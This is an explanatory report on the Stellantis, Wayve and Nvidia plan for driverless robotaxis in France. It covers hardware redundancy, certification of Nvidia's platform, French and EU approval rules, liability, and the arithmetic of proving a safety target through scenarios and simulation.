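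In the French cars, Stellantis's brake controller would detect the leak, Nvidia's operating system would carry the warning, and Wayve's software would have to act on it. Wayve's model learned mostly from human drivers whose brakes presumably worked, so it may have seen few examples of driving with half the usual braking force. A simple rule that slows the car and ends the trip would probably be enough, but the partners have not disclosed who will write and test it.

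Two computers are much safer than one only if they fail independently. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each fails once in 100,000 hours, so that its failure rate *λ* is 10<sup>−5</sup> per hour, and that a safe stop takes a minute, so that *t* is 1/60 of an hour. The rate at which one fails and the other then fails during the stop is

2*λ*²*t* = 2 × (10<sup>−5</sup>)² × 1/60 ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>−12</sup> per hour

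or once in about 300 billion hours. Now suppose that one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both computers, such as overheating or a software bug. The car then loses both about once in 10 million hours, which is 30,000 times as often. Much of the work on a driverless car therefore goes into finding what the main system and its backup have in common. Two identical chips running the same software have a good deal in common.

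### The L4-Ready Platforms

Stellantis says its L4-Ready Platforms meet these needs. The two it has named are the K0 medium-size van and STLA Small, which it identified in October 2025, when it still called the platforms AV-Ready. The K0 is the base of vans such as the Peugeot Expert and Citroën Jumpy, and STLA Small is a base for small electric cars. They are the best available clue to the vehicles for France, but Stellantis named them for a different robotaxi project.

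Stellantis has published little about the equipment. In 2025 it mentioned "system redundancies", advanced sensors and high-performance computing. In June 2026 it added that the sensors are embedded in the vehicle and that its engineers designed the platforms for driverless cars in heavy daily use. It has not specified how it duplicates the steering, brakes and power supply, or how long a car could keep moving on the backup systems. Carmakers often keep such details private during development, but until Stellantis releases them, outsiders cannot verify its claim that the platforms are ready for Level 4.

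Stellantis's own descriptions of the platforms also differ. The 2025 text describes them as reaching Level 4 "through technology upgrades", while in June 2026 Ned Curic, the group's chief engineering and technology officer, said they were designed for driverless operation "from the ground up". The earlier wording fits the K0 better, since vans on that base have been on sale with ordinary controls since 2016. Adapting an existing van is reasonable because Stellantis already has the factories, spare parts and mechanics for it, whereas a new robotaxi would need all of them from scratch. But engineers have to fit duplicate steering, brakes and wiring into a body that wasn't designed for them.

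Heavy use makes the backups harder to maintain. A taxi that drives ten hours a day runs for about as many hours in one year as a private car does in ten. Its backup brake may rarely operate in that time, so it could break without anyone noticing until the main brake failed too. The car has to test its backups regularly, perhaps before every shift, and must not carry passengers if one doesn't respond.

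Stellantis has experience with much larger sensor sets than those in its private cars. Il Messaggero's *Stellantis accelera innovazione nella guida automatizzata con Hi-Drive* describes a Peugeot e-2008 research car with eight lidars, nine cameras and four radars in a roof module. Stellantis built it to collect data and check automated functions in dense city traffic. The cost of the equipment matters much less in a research car than it would in a taxi.

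### Hyperion's sensors and processors

The French cars' sensors and computers are to follow Nvidia's Hyperion, a reference design that gives carmakers a set of parts already tested together and instructions for fitting them. For the current version, Hyperion 10, Nvidia lists 14 cameras, nine radars, one lidar and 12 ultrasonic sensors, which detect objects at very short range. Four more cameras watch the cabin, and outside microphones can pick up sounds such as sirens.

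Hyperion 10 has only one lidar, so the cameras and radars have to compensate if it fails. According to Counterpoint Research, carmakers can "adopt or adapt" this set of sensors, so the French cars may not have exactly the same one.

The computer uses two Nvidia Thor chips. Each can perform up to 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers, or 2,000 trillion on less precise 4-bit numbers. On the 8-bit measure, the pair is about four times as fast as the two Orin chips in the previous design, Hyperion 8, which together perform about 508 trillion.

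These are peak speeds, and a driverless car cannot use all of that computing power for everyday driving if each Thor chip has to be able to take over from the other. NVIDIA described the two chips in Hyperion 8 as providing "redundancy and fail-over safety", and NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Solutions* also lists redundant computing as a feature of the current design. How Wayve's software would divide its work between the chips is not public. The second chip might run a smaller version of the model that could find a safe place to stop but could not continue the trip.

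The phrase "Level 4-ready" also calls for caution because it is a supplier's estimate. Nobody yet knows exactly how much computing power a dependable Level 4 car needs, and Nvidia has already lowered one such estimate. It once wrote that Hyperion 8's two Orin chips had ample computing power for Level 4 self-driving, but its current specifications rate Hyperion 8 only up to Level 3.

The common design lets carmakers buy control units and sensors already qualified against it, which lowers the risk of discovering late that they don't work together, according to eeNews Europe. Bosch, Magna and ZF are among the companies building control units for it. Wayve is also familiar with the design's Thor processor, which it chose for its own third-generation development vehicles, according to S&P Global's *Wayve unveils Gen 3 robot platform powered by NVIDIA DRIVE AGX Thor*.

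### Halos OS and its certificates

Halos OS sits between this hardware and the driving software. NVIDIA's June 2026 article on robotaxi safety describes several layers. Halos Core, the bottom layer, is the successor to an operating system called DriveOS. It includes a hypervisor, a program that keeps other programs on the same chip apart so that, for example, a crash in the passenger display cannot spread to the brakes. Above it, the Halos SDK handles communication between the driving software and the rest of the car. It also ensures that urgent tasks run on time, handles errors and records data for engineers to study later. The Halos Applications layer adds rule-based safety functions such as automatic emergency braking.

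Responding to a cyclist would involve all three companies' products. A camera on a Stellantis car captures an image of the cyclist, and Nvidia's software converts the camera's signal into a standard format. Wayve's network uses the image and other sensor data to decide that the car should slow down. Nvidia's software then passes the command to Stellantis's brakes. If the network fails to detect a cyclist who is clear in the image, the error is Wayve's. But if a fault in another company's product delays the image, Wayve's network may misjudge the cyclist's speed, and investigators would need records from all three companies to find the cause.

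Nvidia's best-documented safety claims concern the lower part of this system. According to its June article, Halos Core is certified and complies with ASIL D, the strictest grade in ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in car electronics. Engineers choose a grade by judging how badly a fault could hurt someone, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily a driver could keep control. A robotaxi has no driver, so usually nobody could keep control, which pushes more of its functions towards the strictest grade.

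Nvidia's wording varies for larger parts of the system. In its product brief for Halos, Nvidia lists DriveOS as "safety certified", but the chip and the base platform only as "safety assessed". It describes Hyperion 10 as a whole as "ASIL-D capable" in its specifications, but claims on its robotaxi page that the redundant computers and sensors meet all ASIL D requirements. "Capable" normally means that a carmaker can build a compliant system from the parts, so Stellantis would still have to show that its finished vehicle complied.

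None of this certifies Wayve's driving. ISO 26262 covers components that malfunction, but a working camera and computer can still run a network that mistakes a cyclist for a shadow. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers that kind of hazard. Nvidia reported in 2025 that the inspection company TÜV Rheinland had independently assessed the safety of Nvidia's own driving software, DRIVE AV, but that assessment doesn't apply to Wayve's software.

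Nvidia also has a laboratory that inspects how partners combine their products with its own. Partners that pass receive a report and a certificate, which they can give to the bodies responsible for type approval, the official certification that a vehicle type meets the rules. The laboratory cannot approve a car itself, but its inspections can save those bodies some work.

It is unclear whether the French cars would use Nvidia's rule-based safety functions. A diagram in the product brief shows an end-to-end model alongside a separate, older kind of system that works in stages. If the model's plan passes validation, the car follows it. Otherwise, the car appears to switch to a fallback plan from the staged system. This setup would give Wayve's model an independent check, which its own safety map may not provide.

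Wayve's engineers may not want Nvidia's system to check their software's driving plans, given their dislike of hand-written safety rules. They have a point, because false alarms can be dangerous too. A car that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind. Wayve could instead rely on Halos Core and the SDK without that check. The partners should disclose the choice early, because it would affect how the cars fail and what evidence regulators should ask for.

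### How Wayve replaced Nvidia's driving software in the plans

Stellantis had been planning robotaxis with Nvidia for a year before the Paris announcement, but with different driving software. Under the October 2025 plan, Stellantis would build the vehicles, and Nvidia would supply Hyperion 10 and its driving software, DRIVE AV. Foxconn would help integrate the hardware, and Uber would operate the service, starting with 5,000 vehicles. According to Europa Press, the Wayve AI Driver replaces DRIVE AV in the French plan.

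| Date | Partners | Level and driving software | Market and target | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Stellantis, Nvidia, Uber, Foxconn | Level 4, Nvidia DRIVE AV | Worldwide, United States first; production from 2028 | No |
| 21 May 2026 | Stellantis, Wayve | Level 2++, Wayve AI Driver | North America first, 2028 | Not disclosed |
| 17 June 2026 | Stellantis, Wayve, Uber | Level 4, Wayve AI Driver | Europe, North America and beyond; no date | No |
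| 9 October 2026 (Turin prototypes) | Stellantis, Wayve | Level 2++, Wayve AI Driver | Demonstration in Italy; sales from 2028, North America first | A demonstration, with no new agreement |
| 23 October 2026 (French plan) | Stellantis, Wayve, Nvidia, French government | Level 4, Wayve AI Driver | France, then the EU; no date | Not disclosed |

The figures from the 2025 plan can't fill the gaps in the French announcement, because the 5,000 vehicles and the 2028 production date belong to a project that would start in the United States and use Nvidia's software. The 2025 memorandum left every company free to work with others, so the French plan doesn't necessarily replace it. In June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that Foxconn also planned to launch a robotaxi service in Taiwan in 2028, starting with routes between airports and cities.

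The May agreement has a clearer product and date than the others. Stellantis is to add Wayve's software to STLA AutoDrive, its driver-assistance platform. S&P Global reported that the first version of AutoDrive, from February 2025, offered Level 3 driving at up to 60 km/h. By comparison, the Wayve product will work on more kinds of road but leave the driver responsible. Stellantis calls the agreement a strategic partnership with "a pathway" to higher levels of automation. The June memorandum covers the use of Wayve's software in robotaxis, but only as something for the companies to explore.

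### Nvidia as supplier and rival

Nvidia will be helping a competitor in France, because it sells its own self-driving software, DRIVE AV, whole or in parts. Like Wayve's software, DRIVE AV is an end-to-end system trained on human driving. Nvidia's newer Alpamayo models produce a path together with a written explanation of the reasoning, which Nvidia says makes each decision transparent and auditable. This is a strong selling point against Wayve, although Alpamayo's explanations may be no more reliable than those from Wayve's own LINGO research.

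The two businesses often appear side by side. In a March 2026 release, Nvidia promoted both Nissan's plan to run Wayve's software on Hyperion and its own plan to launch robotaxis with Uber in Los Angeles and the San Francisco area in the first half of 2027. The robotaxis would use Nvidia software throughout. On the day of the Paris announcement, Potter's *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* covered an Nvidia event in Berlin. Carmakers at the event were building on Hyperion, which they can combine with Alpamayo or their own software. None of the projects there was yet a full commercial service.

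Nvidia has little reason to worry about which software wins in France, because it sells the computers either way and owns part of Wayve. Wayve has more to worry about, because it will depend on a rival for its processor, operating system and part of its safety evidence. Nvidia could, for example, offer carmakers a discount for taking its driving software with the computer, or tune new chips for its own models first. There is no public sign that it has treated Wayve unfairly, and doing so would scare off other customers who write their own software. Still, Wayve would be wise to keep its software working on other companies' chips.

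### The price of interchangeable parts

Stellantis benefits from this rivalry. If Wayve's software falls short, Nvidia's could in principle run on the same computer in the same van, and having that alternative helps Stellantis negotiate. Its agreement with Pony.ai adds a third supplier of driving software, and it could pair any of the three with either of its two named vehicle bases.

However, each combination needs its own work. Nvidia says that with Halos, engineers can add or swap a sensor without rewriting the rest of the driving software. This solves the problem of data formats, but the sensor's view still depends on the vehicle. A camera at the top of a van's windscreen can look over a parked car that would block the view from a Fiat 500e. A van full of passengers and luggage also takes longer to stop and leans more in bends than a small car with one person in it, so the new software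 may run without errors in the van but still brake too late.

Engineers also have to repeat the fault tests for each combination. If they tried 30 faults in 20 traffic situations at five speeds, they would need 3,000 tests for one combination and 18,000 for all six. An update to the driving software could mean repeating many of them. Simulation can handle most of these tests, but engineers must also cut the power or drain a brake circuit in a real vehicle to check the simulation's results.

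Nvidia also wants to reduce this burden. Potter describes Halos Safe, a new set of tools that uses the same scenarios and performance targets in simulation, on test benches and on the road, so that regulators can trace a safety claim back to specific tests. Evidence about the computer could then apply to several vehicles, but tests of how Wayve's model drives a particular van would be harder to reuse for a different model or van.

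Interchangeable parts are most useful to Stellantis before it picks a combination. Once it has tested a Wayve-driven van and gained approval for it, Stellantis would have to repeat much of that work to change the software, and Wayve would be in a stronger position to raise its price. The arrangement makes sense for a carmaker that doesn't yet know whose software will be best. Developing all six combinations would make less sense, and the companies would probably reach a driverless service sooner by concentrating on one.

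### What the Turin prototypes demonstrated

Two weeks before the Paris announcement, Stellantis and Wayve presented a Fiat 500e and a Maserati Grecale driving with Wayve's software at the Wave by Vento event in Turin. The two prototypes went from integration to road tests in under four weeks, according to Motorionline's *Stellantis e Wayve* (2026). Earlier in the year, the companies' first prototype, a Jeep Grand Cherokee, had taken just under two months.

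ClubAlfa's *Stellantis tests hands-free AI across three very different vehicles* reports that the engineers used the same core software in a small city car, a Maserati SUV and a large Jeep, and adjusted its integration for each one. The three differ in size, handling and sensor positions, so this is good evidence for Wayve's claim that its software can move between vehicles. In Quotidiano Piemontese's *L'auto che guida da sola* (2026), a passenger reports that the Maserati steered smoothly, kept its lane and adjusted its distance from the traffic ahead, using only six cameras.

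The prototypes are Level 2++ cars, so the person behind the wheel would have taken over if the computer had crashed during a demonstration. This meant the cars could go on the road without the backups that a driverless vehicle needs. Adding those backups takes longer than installing software because engineers have to design duplicate brakes and steering, get them from suppliers, fit them and test what happens when each one fails.

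The four weeks also ended at the first road tests, with much of the validation still to come. Even the supervised product won't go on sale until 2028, and ClubAlfa's *Fiat 500e and Maserati Grecale begin first Stellantis-Wayve hands-free driving tests* (2026) notes that Stellantis has not announced a European launch for it. The companies say they will design and validate each use of the technology to its own safety requirements.

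None of the three prototypes uses either of the bases that Stellantis named for Level 4. The Maserati has six cameras, while Hyperion has 14, along with nine radars and lidar. A more useful demonstration for France would be a K0 van driving on a closed track at 50 km/h. An engineer would switch off its main computer, and the van would have to find a safe place to stop without anyone touching the controls. Stellantis, Wayve and Nvidia have not announced such a test.

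## How France approves a car that drives itself

Suppose Stellantis fits Wayve's software to a K0 van and wants to sell driverless rides in Lyon. (The partners have announced neither the van nor the city.) The van would need three permissions. The first lets the companies test it on public roads. The second, type approval, certifies the design of the vehicle and its driving system. The third lets a service run specific vans on specific streets, with a specific team supervising them remotely. A company can have the first permission and still be years away from getting the other two.

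| Permission | Who decides | Main evidence | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial permit | The transport minister | Files on the vehicle, the route and the people involved | The permit holder |
| Type approval | A national approval authority | The manufacturer's safety argument, an audit and tests | The manufacturer |
| Approval of the service | The organiser of the service | A safety demonstration and an independent assessor's opinion | The organiser, with separate duties for the designer and the operator |

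### Permission to test

A 2016 ordinance governs French trials of self-driving cars, and a 2019 law extended it to vehicles with nobody in the driver's seat. The transport minister grants the permit after consulting the authorities that manage the roads and local transport. The applicant must show that a person in the vehicle, or watching from outside, can take control at any moment.

Université Gustave Eiffel's *Livrable 4.1.3* (2021), a document from a programme of shuttle trials, sets out what goes into an application. The application includes separate technical files on the vehicle and the experiment, descriptions of the route and computer security, and lists of every road the vehicle will use and the people taking part.

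Wayve and Stellantis would have to explain where the Lyon van would drive and who would step in if it made a mistake. They would not have to prove that it could drive without help, because the safety driver would be there to take over. The permit holder pays any traffic fines the system incurs and can be prosecuted if someone is hurt through the holder's fault in running the system.

### Type approval of the vehicle

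*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets EU rules for approving driverless vehicles. It covers vehicles that work within a predefined area, vehicles that run between two fixed points, and cars that park themselves. A Lyon robotaxi would belong to the first group. Stellantis would probably apply to the French authority, the Centre national de réception des véhicules (CNRV), although it could choose another EU country's authority.

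The central test is whether the vehicle creates an "unreasonable risk". The regulation defines this as a higher overall risk to the people inside and other road users than a human-driven vehicle would pose in a comparable service. A driverless van can therefore pass even if it causes some accidents, as long as the overall risk is no higher.

Some of the requirements are much more exact. Take the cyclist from the earlier example, who rides out around a parked van and into the car's lane. The regulation specifies how late the cyclist can do this before a collision becomes excusable. The car must avoid the cyclist if the time left before impact is at least

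*v* / 2*β* + *ρ* + *τ* / 2

where *v* is the speed at which the car is closing on the cyclist, *β* is its braking power (6 metres per second squared), *ρ* is the 0.1 seconds it needs to start braking, and *τ* is the 0.3 seconds it needs to reach full braking. If the car is doing 40 km/h and the cyclist 15, *v* is 6.9 metres per second and the limit comes to 0.83 seconds, or a gap of just under 6 metres. With a shorter gap, the regulation accepts that the car may only be able to soften the impact. The rule also applies only if the cyclist was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before moving across.

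Other requirements leave more to judgement, such as the rule that the system must interact safely with police officers and road maintenance workers. Wayve's operator had to take over in this kind of situation in Detroit. A remote supervisor would be of limited help in such situations, because the regulation does not let them drive. While the van is stationary, the supervisor may confirm a manoeuvre that the software proposes. After an emergency stop, the supervisor may also ask the software to move the van to a better place nearby, at no more than 6 km/h.

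The approved van would also differ from the test van in how a person could take over. The regulation allows vehicles with both a driver's seat and a driverless mode, but they may switch between manual and driverless driving only when stationary. A safety driver couldn't grab the wheel in moving traffic, the way one did in a test vehicle near Big Ben. Wayve therefore can't use type approval to put a supervised robotaxi on the road and remove the driver later. It would have to use a trial permit for most of the work needed before the driver can be removed.

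The authority reviews the traffic situations that the manufacturer has considered and the safety concept, which describes how the design keeps the vehicle safe in them. It audits the manufacturer's system for managing safety and tests the vehicle in the most relevant situations. It also judges whether the manufacturer's simulations are credible and whether its arrangements for reporting problems on the road are adequate. Most of the evidence comes from the manufacturer, and the authority verifies it through targeted spot checks. No public body could repeat years of development work, so the authority has to work this way, but the assessment then depends heavily on choosing the right things to check.

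The manufacturer that applied for approval remains responsible for the system's safety for as long as the vehicle has it, even after the authority has approved it. In the French project that would presumably be Stellantis, which would then be responsible for software it did not write. An amendment of March 2026, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), requires the manufacturer to have arrangements with its suppliers, such as contracts or a shared quality system, that extend its safety management to them. If Wayve changed how it trains its model, Stellantis would need to know before the new version reached a van in Lyon.

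### The limit of 1,500 vehicles a year

Driverless vehicles get EU approval under a scheme for small series, which exempts them from some of the rules for ordinary cars. In exchange, manufacturers may register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type per year across the EU.

The limit applies to new registrations each year, so a fleet can grow beyond it over time. Registering 5,000 identical vans, the fleet size that Stellantis, Nvidia and Uber planned to start with elsewhere, would take until the fourth year. A van and a small car would presumably count as two types, with 1,500 registrations each. The limit hardly matters for a first service in one French city, but it matters a good deal for the partners' aim of deployment across the EU, because a factory that builds 1,500 driverless vans a year cannot spread its costs over as many vehicles as a normal car plant does.

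The March amendment began to lift the limit, but only for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. The amendment took effect on 24 March, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment of Automated Valet Parking* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) then added valet parking to the list of systems that manufacturers can have approved in unlimited numbers, along with driver-assistance systems that meet UN Regulation 171. The driver-assistance category could give Wayve's supervised Level 2++ product a route to mass production in Europe long before its driverless software has one.

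In the 2022 regulation, the Commission planned to adopt rules by July 2024 for driverless vehicles produced in unlimited series. More than two years after that date, it still had not adopted them for robotaxis.

### The United Nations rules

Many of the technical rules for European cars come from a forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which has members well beyond Europe. On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It also had to amend about 90 existing regulations, many of which were written on the assumption that a car has a driver.

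UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's type approvals, including France. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, lists it as covering cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers. A separate Global Technical Regulation is for countries such as the United States that work under a different agreement. It took about ten years to prepare, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

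Both texts rely on a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe. Kaity Fischer of Wayve said the London trial was helping to build one. Neither text sets a single number that every vehicle must reach. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese official who presented the drafts in March said they depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The benchmark is a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). Auditors must examine the manufacturer's safety management over the system's whole life, and simulation tools must meet their own credibility criteria.

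This approach suits a system like Wayve's, since a fixed list of tests would reveal little about how a learned model behaves in situations the list doesn't cover. It also makes the approval authorities' job harder, because two competent authorities can read the same safety case and disagree. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, an international federation of motoring clubs, treats the rules as a beginning, not as definitive validation of the technology.

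Regulation 185 was probably not yet in force in early December. A new UN regulation normally takes effect at least six months after governments receive formal notice of it, so this one will probably do so in early 2027. Even then, the EU's limit of 1,500 would remain until the Commission added driverless systems to its own list for unlimited series, as it did for valet parking.

### Approval of the service

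Type approval would make the van legal as a product but would not allow it to carry passengers around Lyon without a driver. The EU regulation lets each country regulate how driverless vehicles operate in traffic and in local transport services. France set its rules early, with an ordinance in April 2021 and a decree that June. The rules for passenger services took effect in September 2022, after a change to the international convention on road traffic, which had been written for vehicles with drivers.

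In France, approval covers a whole "automated road transport system". Automobile Club's *Véhicules autonomes un pas dans la mobilité de demain* describes this as the vehicles and the equipment for remote intervention, used on routes or in zones fixed in advance, with rules for operation and maintenance. A van that is safe in a flat suburb might not be safe on the steep streets of the Croix-Rousse in Lyon, or with a badly trained remote supervisor.

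The decree (Journal officiel de la République française, 2021) gives duties to three parties. The designer of the technical system has to show that the design is safe. The operator runs the vehicles and has to keep them safe in service. The organiser is responsible for the service as a whole and decides whether it can open. For a bus line, the organiser would normally be the local transport authority, but for a robotaxi it could be a company. Wayve and Stellantis could together be the designer. They have not named an operator or an organiser, so nobody could yet complete an application for the French project.

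Before relying on the designer, the organiser must obtain an opinion from an *organisme qualifié agréé*, an independent assessor that the state has approved for this work. The assessor examines the safety demonstration at several points, from the general design to the final file for the actual route. STRMTG, the state technical service that oversees the safety of cable cars, trams and similar systems, publishes the list of approved assessors. French officials adapted the method from guided transport. It probably works best for a shuttle on one fixed route, because a robotaxi that can take any street in a zone gives the assessor far more to examine.

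The demonstration has to meet a principle known as GAME (*globalement au moins équivalent*), which requires the new system to be at least as safe overall as an existing system that provides a comparable service. Some risks can rise if others fall by more. If taxis with drivers caused ten injuries per million hours in an area, a driverless service that caused eight would pass. It would pass even if two of the eight came from something taxi drivers almost never do, such as stopping on a tram line, though residents may well resent those two more than the ten they were used to.

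The result also depends on which service the vehicle is compared with. Buses are much safer for their passengers than cars, so a van that replaces a bus route faces a stricter test than the same van replacing a taxi. The government plans to treat robotaxis as a complement to both taxis and public transport, so the choice of comparison could be disputed.

Remote supervision is legal in France only inside such a system, so a private individual could not buy one of these vans and hire a company to supervise it remotely. According to the synopsis by the Ministère de la Transition écologique (2022), the decree rules out remote supervision for partially automated vehicles. For highly automated ones, it requires the safety demonstration, the assessor's opinion and the organiser's decision.

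### Who is liable when nobody is driving

In London, the person in the driver's seat is legally responsible for the whole journey. Under the French ordinance, drivers can avoid criminal liability for what the car does while an approved automated system is in control and working within its conditions of use, according to Automobile Club's *La voiture autonome arrive dans le code de la route*. They are still liable if they ignore a request to take over or an instruction from the police.

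The ordinance makes the vehicle's manufacturer criminally liable if the system causes a death or injury while in control, provided prosecutors can establish a fault. If the Lyon van hit a cyclist, its passengers would not be liable as drivers, and prosecutors would look first at Stellantis. Wayve did not build the vehicle, so this rule would not apply to it, although ordinary negligence law might. The operator could also be at fault, for example by sending out a van with a dirty camera.

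Proving a fault may be difficult when nobody can say why a neural network made a particular decision. A prosecutor would probably have more success proving fault in a person's decision, such as an engineer dismissing a warning from earlier tests or a manager shortening the validation. The records that EU and French rules require would matter because they show what the companies knew and when.

Compensation is a separate and simpler question. Under a 1985 French law, the vehicle's insurer pays people injured in traffic accidents. Victims don't have to prove that anyone committed a crime, so the cyclist would not have to wait for experts to agree about the neural network. The insurer could then try to recover the money from Stellantis, Wayve or Nvidia, which might take years.

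### The operators' complaint

French rules have allowed driverless passenger services since 2022. STRMTG says they cover Level 4 vehicles with no driver on board, "beyond experimentation". But operators at the October conference complained that they could only run experiments. Most of the companies that spoke wanted France to move from trial permits to commercial approval for Level 4, according to Journal Auto's *Véhicule autonome : la France quitte le laboratoire* (2026).

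Both descriptions are right, because they concern different permissions. Gilles Taussin, head of innovation at RATP, the main public transport operator in Paris, said that his company had done several experiments and now needed an approved Level 4 vehicle. French law lets RATP open a driverless service once it has such a vehicle and has shown that the service is safe.

For some vehicles, there is no clear way to apply for approval. Companies pointed to a gap in the UN standards for shuttles that have fewer than ten places and carry standing passengers. The gap affects small shuttles like those France has tested for years, and is a serious problem for rural services. It would not affect a K0 van in which everyone sits.

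The Ministère de la Transition écologique broadly accepts the complaint. In its strategy paper for 2025 to 2027, it describes better safety demonstration and type approval as the last step before driverless vehicles become common. This is a little optimistic, since the cost of running them is also an unsolved problem, but the ministry has identified the right regulatory bottleneck.

### What the ministry promised for 2027

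The main promise from October is a national approval doctrine, written by the CNRV, in the first half of 2027. In French administration, a doctrine explains how an authority will apply existing rules. OKDiario, citing the ministry, reports that this one will provide for step-by-step validation and for safety monitoring throughout the vehicle's life.

A published doctrine could help Stellantis and Wayve a good deal, because they currently have to guess how much simulation the CNRV would accept and how many kilometres it would want on French roads. Knowing this would help them avoid repeating tests. But a doctrine cannot raise the EU limit of 1,500 vehicles or exempt vehicles from the EU's technical requirements. If it appears in June 2027, the partners would still have to assemble the evidence, obtain type approval and then show that the service is safe, so paid driverless rides look unlikely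 before 2028.

The ministry also promised a single contact point for companies with automated driving projects, but gave no date. Without it, our Lyon applicants would deal with the ministry for the trial, the CNRV for the van, and the organiser and an assessor for the service. A single contact point could save them months of correspondence, though they would still have to prove the same things.

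Tabarot named three priority uses: shuttles for public transport, VTAs as a complement to taxis and VTCs, and automated deliveries in towns. The strategy used to favour shuttles, and including VTAs makes room for a Wayve robotaxi. Delivery robots have already been allowed on public roads since 7 August 2026. How VTAs will fit alongside existing taxi and VTC law is undecided, and the ministry has promised only to discuss it with the trade. The government plans to present "concrete achievements" at its Choose France investment summit in January 2027, several months before the doctrine is due.

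### Permits that cross borders

A trial permit from the French minister does not cover trials in Turin or Brussels. On 8 June 2026, France and 16 other countries signed a declaration on coordinating trials of driverless vehicles, according to Euronews' *Les robotaxis arrivent en Europe, l'UE veut accélérer le mouvement* (2026). The signatories included Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden, as well as the EU's transport commissioner, Apostolos Tzitzikostas. Investor.bg's *Европа ускорява внедряването на автономни коли* reports that they will work towards common principles for approval and coordinated permit procedures while carrying out large cross-border trials. By October, 22 countries supported the declaration.

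A declaration only states intent, and each country still issues its own permits. A binding rule may follow. In November, three European Parliament committees backed a draft under which EU countries would recognise each other's authorisations for testing and deploying automated vehicles, subject to common minimum requirements. The vote was 105 to 39, with 21 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety*. The full Parliament was due to vote in December on its position for talks with national governments, which could still change or delete the measure.

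For Wayve this could matter more than the French doctrine, because a permit granted in Lyon might then be valid in Milan. It would also make every country depend on the others being strict. If one authority accepted weak evidence to attract companies, its neighbours would get the cars too, unless the minimum requirements were strict enough to prevent that.

### One error in 100 million hours

None of these rules sets how safe the Lyon van has to be, but Stellantis has given a figure. In Journal Auto's *Des robotaxis attendus en Île-de-France dès 2028* (2026), Anne-Laure Vincke says the company must reach an error rate of 10<sup>−8</sup>, which she says means guaranteeing 100 million hours without the slightest incident. She calls this an absolute condition for deployment. She was presenting a different project, with Pony.ai, but describing the L4-Ready Platform that the Wayve cars would also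 use.

A rate of 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour does not guarantee 100 million hours without an error. It means one error per 100 million hours on average. If errors occur at random at a constant rate *λ*, the probability of having none in *T* hours is

*P*(no errors) = e<sup>−*λT*</sup>

With *λ* = 10<sup>−8</sup> and *T* = 10<sup>8</sup>, this is e<sup>−1</sup>, or about 37%. A fleet that met the target exactly would therefore have about a 63% chance of at least one error in that time.

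Proving the rate takes longer still. To be 95% confident that it is no higher than 10<sup>−8</sup>, Stellantis would need a run without errors so long that a worse fleet would have less than a 5% chance of achieving it. That gives

*T* = ln(20) / *λ* ≈ 3 / 10<sup>−8</sup> = 300 million hours

A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 12 hours a day, would cover 4.38 million hours a year and need about 68 years to reach the required total. A single error would raise that total to about 474 million hours, which would take the same fleet 108 years. The 15 cars that London approved would need more than 4,500 years even without an error.

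Vincke may have meant only hardware failures. A rate of 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour is also the usual target for dangerous random hardware failures at ASIL D, the grade that Nvidia claims for the core of its operating system. Her wording, *sécurité de fonctionnement*, and her focus on the vehicle base both fit this reading. Engineers can support a hardware target without 300 million hours of driving, because they can calculate the rate from the failure rates of individual parts, as in the earlier example of the two computers. If so, the figure covers the brakes, steering and computers, but not Wayve's driving.

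A footnote in the EU regulation gives an indicative figure of 10<sup>−7</sup> deaths per hour of operation, which the Commission based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. This is ten times as lenient as Vincke's figure and counts only deaths, whereas her "incident" could include a scraped bumper. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. Demonstrating even this rate directly would take 30 million hours without a death, or nearly seven years for the fleet of 1,000 cars.

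### How scenarios shorten the wait

Because waiting 68 years is impractical, regulators let manufacturers demonstrate safety with smaller pieces of evidence. The main tool is the scenario, a defined traffic situation such as a cyclist pulling out from behind a van. The EU regulation divides scenarios into ordinary ones, critical ones such as heavy rain or low sun in the cameras, and failures of the vehicle or its software. Manufacturers derive scenarios from recorded traffic and from experts' knowledge of what can go wrong. The Ministère de la Transition écologique (2024) has published a series of French guides on the method, including one on encounters with police officers and emergency vehicles.

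The saving comes from skipping the uneventful hours. Suppose a cyclist pulls out dangerously close to the van once in 1,000 hours, and the van hits the cyclist once in 100,000 such encounters. The two rates multiply to give

10<sup>−3</sup> × 10<sup>−5</sup> = 10<sup>−8</sup> collisions per hour

Stellantis would need 300 million hours on the road to confirm this. In simulation, it could start every run just before the cyclist moves, so 300,000 runs without a collision would give the same confidence about how the van handles the encounter. At ten seconds each, the runs would total about 35 days of simulated driving, and many computers could share the work.

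However, this one scenario uses up the entire allowance of 10<sup>−8</sup>. If there were 1,000 equally dangerous scenarios, each could contribute only 10<sup>−11</sup> and would need about 300 million runs. The calculation also depends on how often cyclists pull out like this in Lyon. If they do it ten times as often as the engineers assumed, the van will have ten times as many collisions.

The simulation has to be accurate too. If simulated cyclists always wobble before they turn and real ones often don't, the van can pass every run by relying on the wobble. The EU and UN rules therefore require evidence that the simulation tools are credible, usually from a comparison with real tests. Engineers can repeat a braking test on a track, but they have few real examples of rare emergencies to compare with the simulation, as with Wayve's generated video.

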